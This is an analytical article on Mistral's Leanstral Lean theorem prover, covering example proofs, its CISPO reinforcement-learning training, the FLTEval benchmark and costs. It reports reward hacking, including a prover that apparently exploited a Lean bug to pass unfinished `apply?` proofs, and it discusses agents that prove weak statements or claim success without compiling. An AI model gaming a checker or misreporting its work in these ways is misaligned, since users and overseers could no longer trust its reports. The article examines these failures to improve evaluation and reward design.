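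However, the repair changes a definition, so tactics can now unfold `T2` automatically throughout the project, which may alter how other proofs behave. It also makes `T2` less distinct from other lists, which the alias's author may not have wanted. Lean would also accept keeping `def` and unfolding `T2` only at the step that needs it, so the project's maintainer can decide which is better.

### From Rocq to Lean

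In its other March example, Mistral pasted in Rocq definitions from a Princeton course page and asked Leanstral to convert them to Lean. The definitions describe Imp, a small teaching language with variables, arithmetic, conditionals and loops.

The central definition is a relation called `ceval`. The statement `ceval c st st'` means that the command `c`, started in state `st`, can finish in state `st'`, where a state records the value of every variable. `ceval` is a relation because some Imp programs loop forever. A Lean function that ran any Imp program would have to return a final state even for those, whereas a relation can leave them without one. Seven rules define `ceval`: one each for doing nothing, assignment and running two commands in sequence, two for conditionals and two for loops. Leanstral also defined `c / st ⇒ st'` as notation for `ceval c st st'`.

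Mistral then gave Leanstral a theorem in Rocq without its proof. The theorem concerns `plus2`, a program with a single command that adds 2 to the variable X. In Lean, the proof starts from this goal:

```
st st' : state
n : Nat
h1 : st "X" = n
h2 : plus2 / st ⇒ st'
⊢ st' "X" = n + 2
```

In words, if X holds `n` in state `st` and running `plus2` takes `st` to `st'`, then X holds `n + 2` in `st'`. Leanstral's proof has six steps.

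1. `change` replaces `h2` with a definitionally equal statement in which the notation and the name `plus2` have disappeared. It now says that an assignment, X := X + 2, leads from `st` to `st'`. Unlike `rw`, `change` unfolds an ordinary `def` without difficulty.

2. `cases h2` asks which rule could have produced this statement. Six of the seven concern other kinds of command, so Lean discards them. The assignment rule remains. It supplies a number, called `m` here, that is the value of X + 2 in the old state, and it identifies `st'` with the old state after X has been set to `m`:

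```
h : aeval (.APlus (.AId "X") (.ANum 2)) st = m
⊢ update st "X" m "X" = n + 2
```

Here `aeval` is the function that evaluates arithmetic, and its first argument is the expression X + 2 in Imp's own syntax. (Leanstral's code calls the new number `n` as well, which Lean permits but which makes the proof harder to read.)

3. `have` records the fact `h` again under the name `this`. The step is harmless but unnecessary, since the proof could have used `h` directly.

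4. `simp only [aeval] at this` simplifies that fact using nothing but the definition of `aeval`. The result is `st "X" + 2 = m`.

5. `rw [update]` expands the definition of `update` in the goal. Looking up X in the new state becomes a choice: if the variable is X, return `m`, and otherwise return its old value.

6. `simp [← this, h1]` finishes the proof. The simplifier resolves the choice, since X is X. The arrow tells it to use `this` from right to left, so it replaces `m` by `st "X" + 2`. With `h1` it replaces `st "X"` by `n`, and both sides become `n + 2`.

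A comment in Leanstral's code wrongly attributes the first step, `change`, to Lean's "equation compiler", the component that processes function definitions by cases. Lean ignores comments, so a file can pass every check even if its comments are wrong.

The proof is correct, but the theorem is weak in two ways that are easy to miss. It assumes that `plus2` finishes, because `h2` supplies a final state. A theorem of the same form about a program that never finishes would be true whatever its conclusion. The theorem would also hold if `plus2` changed every variable other than X. Neither weakness matters much for a one-line program, but anyone specifying a larger one would have to consider both.

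Lean also only checked a theorem against Lean definitions, so it didn't check that the translation matched the Rocq originals. The proof of `plus2_spec` uses only the assignment rule, so it would still succeed if Leanstral had mistranslated the rules for loops. The seven rules in the announcement look right, but a person has to read them to confirm that.

Mistral chose both March demonstrations and doesn't say how many others it tried or how many attempts each took, so they don't show how often Leanstral succeeds. Both are also small compared with the project in *CompCert4Lean* (2026), which describes porting an entire verified C compiler from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks, with one expert directing many AI agents in parallel. The expert intervened 1,071 times, almost always about workflow and coordination, and gave technical direction only three times. Separate audits checked whether the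 Lean version corresponded to the original, because proofs alone could not establish that.

### Many attempts and one checker

A proof attempt can fail because of one unlucky choice near the start, so it often makes sense to run several at once, each on its own copy of the project. If each attempt independently has probability p of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

```
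1 − (1 − p)^k
```

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 0.2, the chance that at least one of k = 8 attempts succeeds is about 83%. Lean identifies which attempts succeeded, so the user can keep one and delete the rest without reading them.

Real attempts are less independent than the formula assumes because they come from the same model, which may lack the same idea every time. On FLTEval, the March model scored 21.9 with one attempt and 31.9 with sixteen. If each attempt had an independent 21.9% chance of solving each task, sixteen attempts would have scored about 98. More attempts mostly help with tasks that the model can already solve some of the time.

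Starting again gives the agent a chance to try a different strategy, which may help because Yao suggests that agents become anchored to the first one they try. On the hardest group of tasks, GPT-5.4 solved 20 of 62 in its first 20 calls and another 30 in the next 15, possibly because it had changed direction. But when Yao tested a system that divided the work among separate agents, it cost less on tasks of medium difficulty and did worse than a long uninterrupted run on the hardest ones. Leang and colleagues likewise found that correcting an attempt with feedback beat independent retries on difficult problems. It is probably sensible to run a few long attempts in parallel.

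All of this requires a fixed statement. If each attempt can also choose what to prove, those with weak statements are more likely to pass the checker, because weak statements are the easiest to prove. Suppose eight agents must each specify and verify a sorting function. The first to finish may well have proved only that the output is in order, which is also true of a function that always returns an empty list. Running eighty agents would make this more likely.

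Systems that write their own statements therefore need another kind of check. In Leang and colleagues' system, a language model compares each formal statement with the original problem before any proof begins, and rejects statements that drop a condition or assume too much. They call the final result a "soft" certificate because this judge can be wrong. *AIProver* (2026), which translates written mathematics into Lean, also uses a judge, but to decide whether a formal proof follows the strategy of the written one.

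Definitions are harder still, because a definition contains no claim that Lean could refute. The model card for Leanstral 1.5 includes an example. In a sample reply written without access to Lean, the model defines a counter, states in a comment that it can only increase by 1, and then includes a rule that doubles it. The model then offers a simpler counter without the doubling rule and a lemma that one step leads from 0 to every positive number, and it calls the proof trivial. The lemma is false, since one step from 0 reaches only 1. With access to Lean, the model would have found that every attempt to prove the lemma failed, but the doubling rule would have compiled without error.

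## How was Leanstral trained?

Mistral trained Leanstral 1.5 in three stages: mid-training on Lean text, supervised fine-tuning on examples of good work, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts proofs and learns from whether Lean accepts them. In its July announcement, Mistral names all three stages but describes only the third in any detail. *AIProver*, a paper on another model built from Leanstral 1.5, summarises Mistral's recipe and provides most of the detail on the first two.

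Mistral disclosed much less about the March model. In its March announcement, it said it had trained the model for "operating in realistic formal repositories", but not how. It is unclear whether Leanstral 1.5 builds on the March model. Mistral's model card lists the March model as the base, but *AIProver* says Leanstral 1.5 started from Mistral Small 4, the general model behind the March version. If *AIProver* is right, Mistral trained Leanstral 1.5 afresh, and the model card may list the March model only to mark the new version as an update.

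### Learning Lean and learning to be an agent

In mid-training, the model keeps learning to predict the next token of a text, as it did in its initial training. For Leanstral 1.5, the text included 6.5 billion tokens of Lean. (The match with its 6.5 billion active parameters appears to be a coincidence.) Mathlib contains far fewer tokens. Even if it had grown tenfold since 2021, to five million lines, it would hold only about 100 million tokens at 20 tokens a line. The rest presumably came from other Lean projects, machine-written proofs or repeated passes over the same text.

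A model that can continue a Lean file may still fail to search the library or run a build when it should. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it when to do so by imitation. Half of the tokens that Leanstral learned to produce at this stage came from traces, which are records of an agent's work on a Lean task. Mistral filtered the traces to avoid teaching the model to declare success without compiling or to refuse feasible tasks. The first habit is especially harmful in Vibe, whose loop ends when the model stops requesting actions. Mistral's standing instructions for Leanstral in Vibe, which *AIProver* reproduces, also forbid claiming completion without verification and state that no task is too difficult, "even one as hard as FLT or RH" (Fermat's Last Theorem or the Riemann hypothesis).

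An experiment in *AIProver* suggests that these agent skills are separate from knowledge of Lean and easy to damage. The researchers fine-tuned Leanstral 1.5 on about 23,500 pairs of written and formal mathematics, with no agent traces. They asked both the original and fine-tuned versions to translate 771 research-level passages into Lean, with four attempts at each. Without tools, the fine-tuned version produced a file that compiled for 29.3% of the passages, compared with 18.4% for the original. With tools, in a scaffold adapted from Vibe, the fine-tuned version succeeded on 30.6% and the original on 57.6%. The missing traces may not fully explain this result, because the researchers also switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning during fine-tuning.

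### Two environments for practice

Reinforcement learning needs tasks that the model can attempt and a way to score the results. Mistral used two such environments.

In the *multiturn environment*, Leanstral receives a theorem statement and must prove or disprove it. It submits a proof, gets Lean's feedback and tries again until it succeeds or uses up its budget. To disprove a statement, it proves the negation. For example, it could disprove the claim that `double n = n + 2` for every `n` by showing that `double 0` is 0, not 2.

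The option to disprove makes false statements useful for training. If the model could only try to prove them, every attempt would fail however well it reasoned. Collections of formal problems contain plenty of false statements. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automated checks on five widely used Lean benchmarks and their variants and found 398 defects that a machine could confirm, including theorems with counterexamples.

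In the *code-agent environment*, Leanstral works in a file system with a shell and the language server, much as it does for users. The tasks are long and include completing partial proofs in a repository and building auxiliary lemmas. At the end, Mistral's version of SafeVerify checks the result against a list of target theorems. Leanstral can reorganise the work in any way, provided that it proves those theorems.

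Mistral ran this training inside Vibe, so Leanstral probably works best there. The standing instructions tell the model to use the tools it has, which may differ from those in training. Mistral says it trained Leanstral 1.5 primarily for mathematics, so the model's ability to verify software comes largely from skills it learned on other problems.

### How CISPO turns results into updates

Mistral updated the model after each batch of attempts using a rule called CISPO (Clipped IS-weight Policy Optimization, where IS stands for importance sampling). The Chinese AI company MiniMax introduced CISPO in *MiniMax-M1* (2025), its paper on the reasoning model of the same name.

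The model attempts each problem several times. CISPO then makes the tokens in better-than-average attempts more likely and those in worse attempts less likely. The size of the push depends on the attempt's *advantage*, which compares its reward R with the rewards of the whole group:

```
A = (R − mean of group) / (standard deviation of group)
```

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each successful attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failed one about −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore want problems that the model solves only sometimes. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) describes another Lean agent, whose training leaves out problems that the model has already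 proved more than three times.

Generating attempts is slow, so developers often update the model several times from one batch. After the first update, the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the attempts, and the method has to correct for the difference. CISPO adjusts the parameters to maximise this objective:

```
J(θ) = E[ (1/N) · Σᵢ Σₜ sg(min(rᵢₜ, c)) · Aᵢ · log π_θ(oᵢₜ) ]

where rᵢₜ = π_θ(oᵢₜ) / π_old(oᵢₜ)
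```

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The model's parameters |
| E | The average over problems and groups of attempts |
| N | The total number of tokens in a group of attempts |
| oᵢₜ | Token number t of attempt number i |
| π_θ(oᵢₜ) | The probability that the current model gives this token, after the problem and the preceding tokens |
| π_old(oᵢₜ) | The probability that the model gave it when it wrote the attempt |
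| rᵢₜ | The importance weight, the ratio of those two probabilities |
| c | The cap on the importance weight |
| Aᵢ | The advantage of attempt i |
| sg | "Stop-gradient", an instruction to treat the weight as a fixed number when computing the update |

MiniMax's general formula also allows a lower limit on the weight, but MiniMax didn't use one.

The older standard method, PPO (proximal policy optimization), has a different term for each token:

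```
min( r · A,  clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )
```

`clip` keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Mistral's announcement doesn't give its settings, so this example uses ε = 0.2 for PPO-style clipping and c = 5 for CISPO, the values from *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a study of language models as bargaining agents. Suppose the word "Wait" had a probability of 0.01 when the model wrote a successful attempt, the first update raised this to 0.03, and the advantage is 1. The importance weight is then 0.03 / 0.01 = 3.

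Under PPO, the term is min(3, 1.2) = 1.2. A slight further change in the word's probability would leave the term at 1.2, so its gradient is zero. The word has no further effect on training from this batch unless its probability falls back. Under CISPO, the weight of 3 is below the cap, so the word keeps its gradient, multiplied by 3. The table shows the multiplier at three probabilities:

| Current probability | r | Multiplier under PPO | Multiplier under CISPO |
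|---|---|---|---|
| 0.011 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.03 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.08 | 8 | 0 | 5 |

PPO's upper limit mainly affects rare tokens, because a token that starts with a probability of 0.9 can't exceed a ratio of 1.11, while one that starts at 0.01 can easily triple. MiniMax found that after the first of 16 rounds of updates, the limit was excluding words such as "Wait" and "Recheck" from its model's training. These words often mark a change of direction in the reasoning. An agent stuck on a proof also needs to change direction, which may be why CISPO appealed to Mistral.

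The cap makes the gradient slightly biased, which MiniMax accepted in exchange for more stable training. In MiniMax's own test on competition mathematics, CISPO matched DAPO, a PPO-style method with a higher upper limit, in half as many training steps. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) provides a more independent comparison, on a model with 8 billion parameters. In a basic set-up, replacing DAPO with CISPO greatly raised the model's eventual performance. After the researchers improved the rest of their recipe, the two methods reached similar performance, though CISPO did so more efficiently and was less sensitive to its settings. Neither test involved Lean, so it is hard to say how much CISPO contributed to Leanstral.

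### Lean as the judge

MiniMax's training shows why a proof checker is useful. The company removed proof questions from its mathematics data, along with true-or-false questions that a model could guess. For tasks without a simple check, it used another language model as the judge. That judge favored longer answers even when the reasoning was no better, so MiniMax had to monitor this bias throughout training. Lean makes proof questions some of the easiest to score, because a model can't pass the kernel's check by guessing or raise its score by padding the proof.

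However, compilation alone would be a poor reward, because a file can compile with a `sorry`, an added axiom or an easier theorem in place of the intended one. Reinforcement learning can make such false successes common even if they start as rare accidents. If one attempt in eight is rewarded for a false success and the other seven fail, its advantage is about 2.65, compared with 1.73 for each of the two valid proofs above. The update then makes every step of that attempt more likely.

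Something like this seems to have happened to DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, an open-weight prover from 2025. The tactic `apply?` searches the library for useful lemmas while someone is writing a proof, and leaving it in the finished proof is equivalent to writing `sorry`. Because of a bug in Lean before version 4.20.0, some of these proofs compiled without the usual warning. Ammanamanchi and colleagues count at least three among the proofs that DeepSeek claimed. *LeanTree* (2025) suggests that the 7-billion-parameter model learned to exploit this bug during reinforcement learning, which might explain why it beat DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter version on some problems. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) gave the smaller model 128 attempts at each of 659 university competition problems. Eight of its apparent solutions compiled with no visible `sorry` but still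 depended on the axiom behind `sorry`.

Mistral's reward is stricter. According to *AIProver*, it excludes `sorry` and non-standard axioms, and in the code-agent environment SafeVerify also guards against altered theorems. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend the strictest available verification for rewards of this kind. The standing instructions also tell Leanstral to avoid the tactic `native_decide`, saying "It is not good for you." The tactic relies on compiled code and a non-standard axiom, so the reward excludes proofs that use it. In one environment, Leanstral also gets partial credit, independent of Lean's checks, for including a block of reasoning in its answer.

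A verdict on the finished work also gives little guidance about which decisions in a long attempt were good. An agent may make a hundred good decisions and one bad one, and if the proof fails, CISPO pushes against all of them equally. Lean can provide more detail by checking individual tactics. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes a method that also uses these tactic-level verdicts, and reports better results than whole-proof rewards alone in most of its tests on two benchmarks.

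### What the reward leaves out

In both environments, Leanstral receives the theorems it has to prove. As Mistral describes the training, the model therefore gets no reward for stating a theorem correctly. This can matter a lot, as the translation test in *AIProver* shows. With tools, Leanstral 1.5 produced a file that compiled for 57.6% of the passages, but a complete proof of the right theorem for only 15.7%. Allowing unfinished proofs, marked with `sorry`, raised the share with the right theorem only to 19.8%, so they account for little of the gap. These figures are approximate because language models judged the results, and the task differs from those in Leanstral's training.

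*AIProver* trained its own model with a graded reward. A complete proof of the wrong theorem earns 0.30, an unfinished proof of the right theorem earns 0.50, and a complete proof of the right theorem earns at least 0.90. Because failed attempts can earn different amounts, the model can learn from a problem even when it never solves it. The model reached 36.7% on the same test, compared with 22.6% for Leanstral in a scaffold that the researchers optimised for it. They also changed other parts of the training, so the reward may explain only part of the difference. The method needs a correct formal version of every training theorem for comparison, which limits it to mathematics that has already been formalised.

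Readability is harder to score. *AIProver* uses length as a rough measure and deducts up to 0.10 if a proof is much shorter or longer than the reference, partly because very short proofs tend to rely on heavy automation such as the `grind` tactic. Mistral's instructions encourage Leanstral to use `grind` whenever possible. This makes sense if the only aim is to get the proof accepted, but someone who later has to repair the proof may learn little from it.

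The reward also doesn't measure the quality of definitions. In the code-agent environment, Leanstral can add its own definitions and lemmas, but SafeVerify checks only the target theorems. A definition that would simplify many later proofs gets no more reward than one that barely supports the current proof. *AIProver* cites an expert review of a large formalisation produced by Anthropic's Claude, which found that the model repaired individual proofs well but wrote poor definitions and interfaces. Claude's training may differ from Leanstral's, but one would expect this pattern from a model that learned mainly by getting proofs accepted.

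## How well does Leanstral do in a real proof repository?

Mistral's own benchmark, FLTEval, tests how well an agent writes definitions, which the training reward largely doesn't measure. Each task comes from a pull request to the Fermat's Last Theorem project and requires an agent to complete every proof and correctly define any new mathematical concepts. Competition benchmarks usually supply the definitions and require one proof at a time, so FLTEval is closer to the work in a Lean project, though it is also harder to score.

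### The project behind the tasks

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, with help from Richard Taylor on one part. According to the project's introductory page, Imperial College London's *Fermat's Last Theorem*, Kevin Buzzard leads the formalisation and Taylor planned most of its route, which is a modern variant of the original proof.

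Contributors work from a *blueprint*, a document that explains the mathematics in ordinary language and in small steps. The blueprint is long, and in one copy of the repository 69% of the code is TeX, the typesetting language that mathematicians use, while 28% is Lean. An agent that can read the blueprint may start a task with much of the argument already worked out. Without it, the agent has to find the mathematics as well as the Lean code. Mistral doesn't say whether its agents could read the blueprint.

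An index entry for the repository, *FLT* (Buzzard and Taylor, 2025), lists 744 pull requests. Many would make poor tasks, because pull requests also update dependencies and fix typos. Mistral has released FLTEval as open source, but its announcements don't specify how many tasks it contains, how Mistral chose them or whether partly finished work earns credit.

The question of credit makes an enormous difference. Suppose that every pull request contains ten lemmas and that an agent has an independent 86% chance of proving each one. If a task counts only when all ten proofs are complete, the agent's score is

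```
0.86^10 ≈ 0.22, or 22%
```

This is almost exactly what the March model scored. If each lemma earned credit, the same agent would score 86%. Mistral's phrase "completing all formal proofs" suggests an all-or-nothing rule, under which the score is the percentage of pull requests that the agent finished. An agent with a low score could then still have done a lot of useful work.

### Grading a definition

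Lean can't tell whether a definition is the intended one, so a grader needs other evidence of what it should be. Mistral doesn't explain how FLTEval handles this. It used a version of *SafeVerify* in training, though, and that tool gives an idea of what an automatic check can do. SafeVerify compares a submission with a target file, in which `sorry` marks the parts that the agent must fill in. A target might contain these lines:

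```lean
def double (n : Nat) : Nat := sorry

theorem double_zero : double 0 = 0 := sorry
```

The submission must contain a definition and a theorem with the same names and types as those in the target. Because the target leaves the body of `double` blank, the agent can supply any body of the right type, including one that always returns 0. It can then prove `double_zero` with `rfl`, and SafeVerify will accept the file. If the target also included the theorem `double n = 2 * n`, only a function that doubles its input would pass.

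So the check depends on the theorems that come with the definition. In a research project, a pull request may introduce a concept with a few basic facts, and the theorems that test it thoroughly may arrive months later. If a complete definition uses one that the target leaves blank, SafeVerify also lets the agent change both. Definitions in modern number theory build on one another in long chains, so one blank can leave many definitions open to change.

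FLTEval has an advantage over everyday use because the project's contributors have already written a definition for each task. A grader could require a Lean proof that the agent's definition agrees with theirs. If both are functions of the same type, the statement to prove is an ordinary equation. But two correct definitions can express the same idea in different ways, with no simple equation between them, and a grader that required one would reject good work. A person or a language model could judge such cases more flexibly but would make some mistakes.

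### Answers in public view

The finished definitions and proofs in each merged pull request are public, so a model may have seen them in training, and an agent with a shell might find them in the repository's history or online. *LiveLeanTriathlon*, a 2026 benchmark of formalised theorems, guards against this leakage by leaving the proofs out of its public repository and supplying them on request. Mistral can't do this with somebody else's project. It could have used only pull requests newer than each model's training data and cut the agents off from the internet, but it mentions neither precaution.

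Leanstral may have benefited more than its competitors from seeing the merged code in training, since Mistral trained at least version 1.5 on billions of extra tokens of Lean. Outsiders can't check, because the training data isn't public. The scores are somewhat reassuring, because a model that had memorised the merged code should finish far more than a fifth of the tasks. Still, a few remembered answers would be enough to create a lead of a few points. The problem is also getting worse, because in August 2026 Anthropic published a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, written by Claude, that builds partly on the Imperial College project.

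### The March results

In March, Mistral compared Leanstral with three of Anthropic's Claude models. The last column, calculated from Mistral's costs, shows how many times more the Opus run cost.

| Model | Attempts per task | Score | Cost of the run | Opus cost ÷ this cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leanstral | 1 | 21.9 | $18 | 92 |
| Leanstral | 2 | 26.3 | $36 | 46 |
| Leanstral | 4 | 29.3 | $72 | 23 |
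| Leanstral | 8 | 31.0 | $145 | 11 |
| Leanstral | 16 | 31.9 | $290 | 5.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 23.0 | $184 | 9.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 23.7 | $549 | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 39.6 | $1,650 | 1 |

With one attempt each, Leanstral came last, just behind Haiku and Sonnet. Mistral gives no margins of error, but the gaps between these three are too small to rank them reliably. If the scores are percentages of tasks solved in a single run, the 0.7-point gap between Haiku and Sonnet implies at least about 125 tasks, because with fewer, a single task would change the score by more than that. With 125 tasks, a score near 22 would have a standard error of about 3.7 points. With 500, it would still be about 1.9, slightly more than Sonnet's lead over Leanstral.

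If there were 125 tasks, each attempt at a task cost about 14 cents with Leanstral and about $13 with Opus. With more tasks, both figures would be lower.

Mistral also tested three open-weight models from Chinese companies, all much larger than Leanstral. It reports scores of about 16.6 for GLM5, which has 744 billion parameters, and about 20.1 for Kimi-K2.5, which has a trillion, and says both struggled to improve with more attempts. Leanstral beat them with one attempt. Qwen3.5, with 397 billion parameters, reached 25.4 with four attempts, which Leanstral passed with two. Mistral measures efficiency by the number of attempts, which probably understates Leanstral's advantage, because Qwen3.5 uses 17 billion parameters for each token and Leanstral uses 6.5 billion.

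All the models ran in Mistral Vibe, which Mistral did not modify for the evaluation. Using one scaffold keeps the comparison simple, but it may favour Leanstral, which Mistral built to work in Vibe. The scaffold can affect results a lot, as it did for Leanstral 1.5 in the translation test in *AIProver*. Claude might also do better in a scaffold designed for it, in which case Mistral's table understates its ability.

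### Is Opus 92 times as expensive?

Mistral says Opus's cost is "92 times higher than running Leanstral". The ratio is correct (1,650 / 18 ≈ 92), but it compares an Opus run that scored 39.6 with a Leanstral run that scored 21.9. More attempts raise both Leanstral's score and its cost. At its highest score in the table, Leanstral is still 7.7 points behind Opus, which then costs 5.7 times as much.

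The comparison with Sonnet is more convincing. With two attempts, Leanstral scored 2.6 points more than Sonnet did with one, at about a fifteenth of the cost. Sonnet would presumably also improve with a second attempt, but that would double its cost to about $1,100. On a fixed budget, several cheap attempts are a fair alternative to one expensive attempt if the user can tell which attempt succeeded.

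A user who runs several attempts can rely on Lean to check the proofs, but not to check whether the definitions are the right ones. This is a problem with any pass@k score on FLTEval. If success requires a correct definition, the grader can compare every attempt with the contributors' answer, but a user working on a new problem has no such answer. The user may have sixteen files that all compile, with several different definitions, and must read them to pick one. Mistral AI describes Lean as "a perfect verifier" for parallel attempts, which is true only once someone has settled the statements and definitions.

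A team could also run Leanstral first and give Opus only the tasks that Leanstral fails. Four Leanstral attempts at every task would cost $72 and finish 29.3% of them. If Opus cost the same on every task, the remaining tasks would cost about $1,170, for a total of roughly $1,240 instead of $1,650 with Opus alone. The real saving would probably be smaller than this 25% or so, because the remaining tasks would be harder than average and Opus would likely work longer on them. The team should finish at least as many tasks as with Opus alone, again assuming that it can recognise a wrong definition.

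The dollar figures are hard to interpret because Mistral doesn't explain how it priced Leanstral's work, and its own endpoint was free or nearly free at the time. For anyone who runs the weights on their own hardware, the cost per attempt depends mainly on how busy the hardware is, because a mostly idle server costs nearly as much as one that runs proofs around the clock.

### What sixteen attempts achieved

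Mistral says that Leanstral's score "continues to scale linearly" with more attempts. Its own table contradicts this. Each doubling of the number of attempts added less than the one before: 4.4 points, then 3.0, 1.7 and 0.9. If every extra attempt had added as much as the second one did, sixteen attempts would have scored

```
21.9 + 15 × 4.4 = 87.9
```

On a looser meaning of "linear", each doubling would add the same 4.4 points. Four doublings would then give 21.9 + 4 × 4.4 = 39.5, almost exactly Opus's score, but Leanstral reached 31.9. The first doubling cost about $4 per point gained, and the last cost about $160 per point.

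A commenter on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, made the same objection the day after the release. Judging Mistral's chart by eye, the commenter thought the three Chinese models scaled linearly and Leanstral did not, which is roughly the opposite of Mistral's account.

The shrinking gains also reveal something about the tasks. Let pᵢ be the chance that one attempt solves task i, and let N be the number of tasks. If attempts at the same task are independent, the expected score after k attempts is

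```
score(k) = (100 / N) · Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k]
```

If every task had the same 21.9% chance, sixteen attempts would solve about 98% of them. At the other extreme, if the model always solved some tasks and never solved the rest, extra attempts would add nothing. Leanstral's scores are much nearer the second case. For example, suppose that out of 100 tasks,

- the model solves 12 every time
- it has a 60% chance on each of 15
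- it has a 15% chance on each of 5
- it can't solve the other 68

This invented mixture reproduces the reported scores to within half a point:

| Attempts | Same chance on every task | Invented mixture | Leanstral's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.9 | 21.8 | 21.9 |
| 2 | 39.0 | 26.0 | 26.3 |
| 4 | 62.8 | 29.0 | 29.3 |
| 8 | 86.2 | 30.6 | 31.0 |
| 16 | 98.1 | 31.6 | 31.9 |

Other mixtures would also fit, but not ones in which the model had a realistic chance of solving many of the unsolved tasks. About 68% of the tasks remained unsolved after sixteen attempts. If the model had a 5% chance per attempt on some of them, attempts nine to sixteen would have solved a further 22% of that group. Those attempts raised the score on the whole benchmark by only 0.9 points, so at most about 4 tasks in 100 can have had such a chance. For tasks with a 1% chance, the limit is about 13 in 100. The March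 model therefore had almost no chance on most of the unsolved tasks, and would probably still have failed most of them after a hundred attempts.

Some tasks may be impossible for any model, perhaps because the grader accepts only a particular form of definition or the task leaves out information that the original contributor had. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found many faults in more established Lean benchmarks. But impossible tasks can't explain all of Leanstral's failures. Opus solved 39.6% of the tasks in one attempt, so at least 7.7% were solvable even though Leanstral failed them in all sixteen attempts.

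### Leanstral 1.5 on the same benchmark

Leanstral 1.5 made progress on these tasks. Mistral AI reports a score of 28.9 with one attempt and 43.2 with eight. If the tasks were the same as in March, Leanstral 1.5 solved at least 11.3% of them in eight attempts after the March model had failed them in sixteen. Its score also rose more with repeated attempts, by 14.3 points between one attempt and eight, compared with 9.1 for the March model, which suggests that it sometimes solves tasks the March model never did.

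The July announcement gives the March model's score with eight attempts as 31.9, but the March table gives 31.0 for eight attempts and 31.9 for sixteen. Mistral may have rerun the test, but more likely copied the figure from the wrong row, since the score for one attempt is unchanged at 21.9. If so, the improvement with eight attempts was 12.2 points rather than 11.3.

Mistral says that Leanstral 1.5 surpasses Opus 4.6 "at one-seventh the cost". This is a much better argument for the model than the factor of 92 in March, because this time the more expensive run scored lower. A seventh of Opus's $1,650 is about $236, or roughly $29 for each attempt at the whole benchmark, compared with $18 for the March model. The two versions are the same size and should cost about the same per token, so Leanstral 1.5 probably works longer on each task.

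Leanstral 1.5 leads Opus by 3.6 points, but it had eight attempts at each task and Opus had one. With one attempt each, Opus leads by 10.7 points. The 3.6-point lead is also fairly uncertain. With 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 3 points if the two models' results were independent. The true figure is probably smaller because both models worked on the same tasks, but Mistral hasn't published the task-by-task results needed to calculate it.

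Opus 4.6 was also no longer the obvious model to compare Leanstral with. Galois' *FVSpec*, a 2026 benchmark that turns tests from Python projects into Lean specifications, evaluated Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Mistral doesn't give an FLTEval score for either. The open models in its July comparison may also be the same three it used in March, since it describes them as 3 to 10 times larger than Leanstral, which fits those three. No other group appears to have published FLTEval results, even though Mistral has released the benchmark. Leanstral's lead over Opus 4.6 is therefore weak evidence of how it compares with the strongest models available when version 1.5 came out, and weaker evidence of how it compares with those available now.

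### Would a maintainer merge it?

FLTEval takes its tasks from pull requests, but a pull request with finished proofs may still not be merged, because maintainers also want code that other people can read and build on. Mathlib's reviewers are particularly strict about this, and their limited time has become a bottleneck for the library's growth, according to Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026). Their paper, *MathlibPR*, uses Mathlib's history to test whether AI could help with the reviewing. Models and agents, including Codex and Claude Code, struggled to distinguish pull requests that were ready to merge from others that compiled but that contributors later revised or never got merged.

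*ProofJudge* (2026), a system in which AI agents grade the quality of Lean proofs, is more encouraging. In one example, a contributor to Mathlib had written a correct proof that rebuilt a result the library already contained. The version that maintainers eventually merged replaced the whole proof with one line:

```lean
H.restrictPreimage s
```

The AI judge searched the library, found the existing result and marked the first version down for not using it. Every model the researchers tried as a judge did the same in every run. But the researchers chose this example to illustrate a correct evaluation, and finding a duplicate is easier than deciding whether a new definition will still be convenient in a year. The two papers are compatible if AI reviewers can find specific faults but are poor at deciding whether a contribution should be merged.

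By Mistral's description, FLTEval would give the long proof and the one-line version the same score. Leanstral might be especially prone to reproving existing results, since its training rewards accepted proofs whether or not the result was already proved. The tools in lean-lsp-mcp can find those results, but the model has to search before it starts proving. Mistral has not published how often Leanstral searches first or how much rewriting its successful attempts need before they can be added to the project, both of which maintainers would want to know.

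## Where does Leanstral stand among AI theorem provers?

Because there are no outside FLTEval scores, comparing Leanstral with other AI provers requires benchmarks of separate theorems. The main one is PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from the Putnam Competition, a contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. The contest is so hard that the median score is typically zero out of 120.

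### The field in March 2026

When Mistral released the first Leanstral, provers differed widely in how they looked for proofs and in how much of them outsiders could use.

| System | How it looks for a proof | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Writes whole proofs, with many samples per theorem | Weights |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | Writes whole proofs and revises them using Lean's errors | Weights |
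| AlphaProof (Google DeepMind) | Searches a tree of possible tactics | A paper |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 (ByteDance) | Works as an agent with Lean tools, lemma by lemma | A paper |
| Aleph Prover (Logical Intelligence) | Builds proofs from lemmas, about 18 on average | Results |
| Aristotle (Harmonic) | Combines Lean proof search with informal reasoning that proposes lemmas | A paper and an online service |
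| AxiomProver (Axiom Math) | Runs an ensemble of agents | Finished proofs |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | Gives Claude Code a set of Lean tools | The tools, but not the model |

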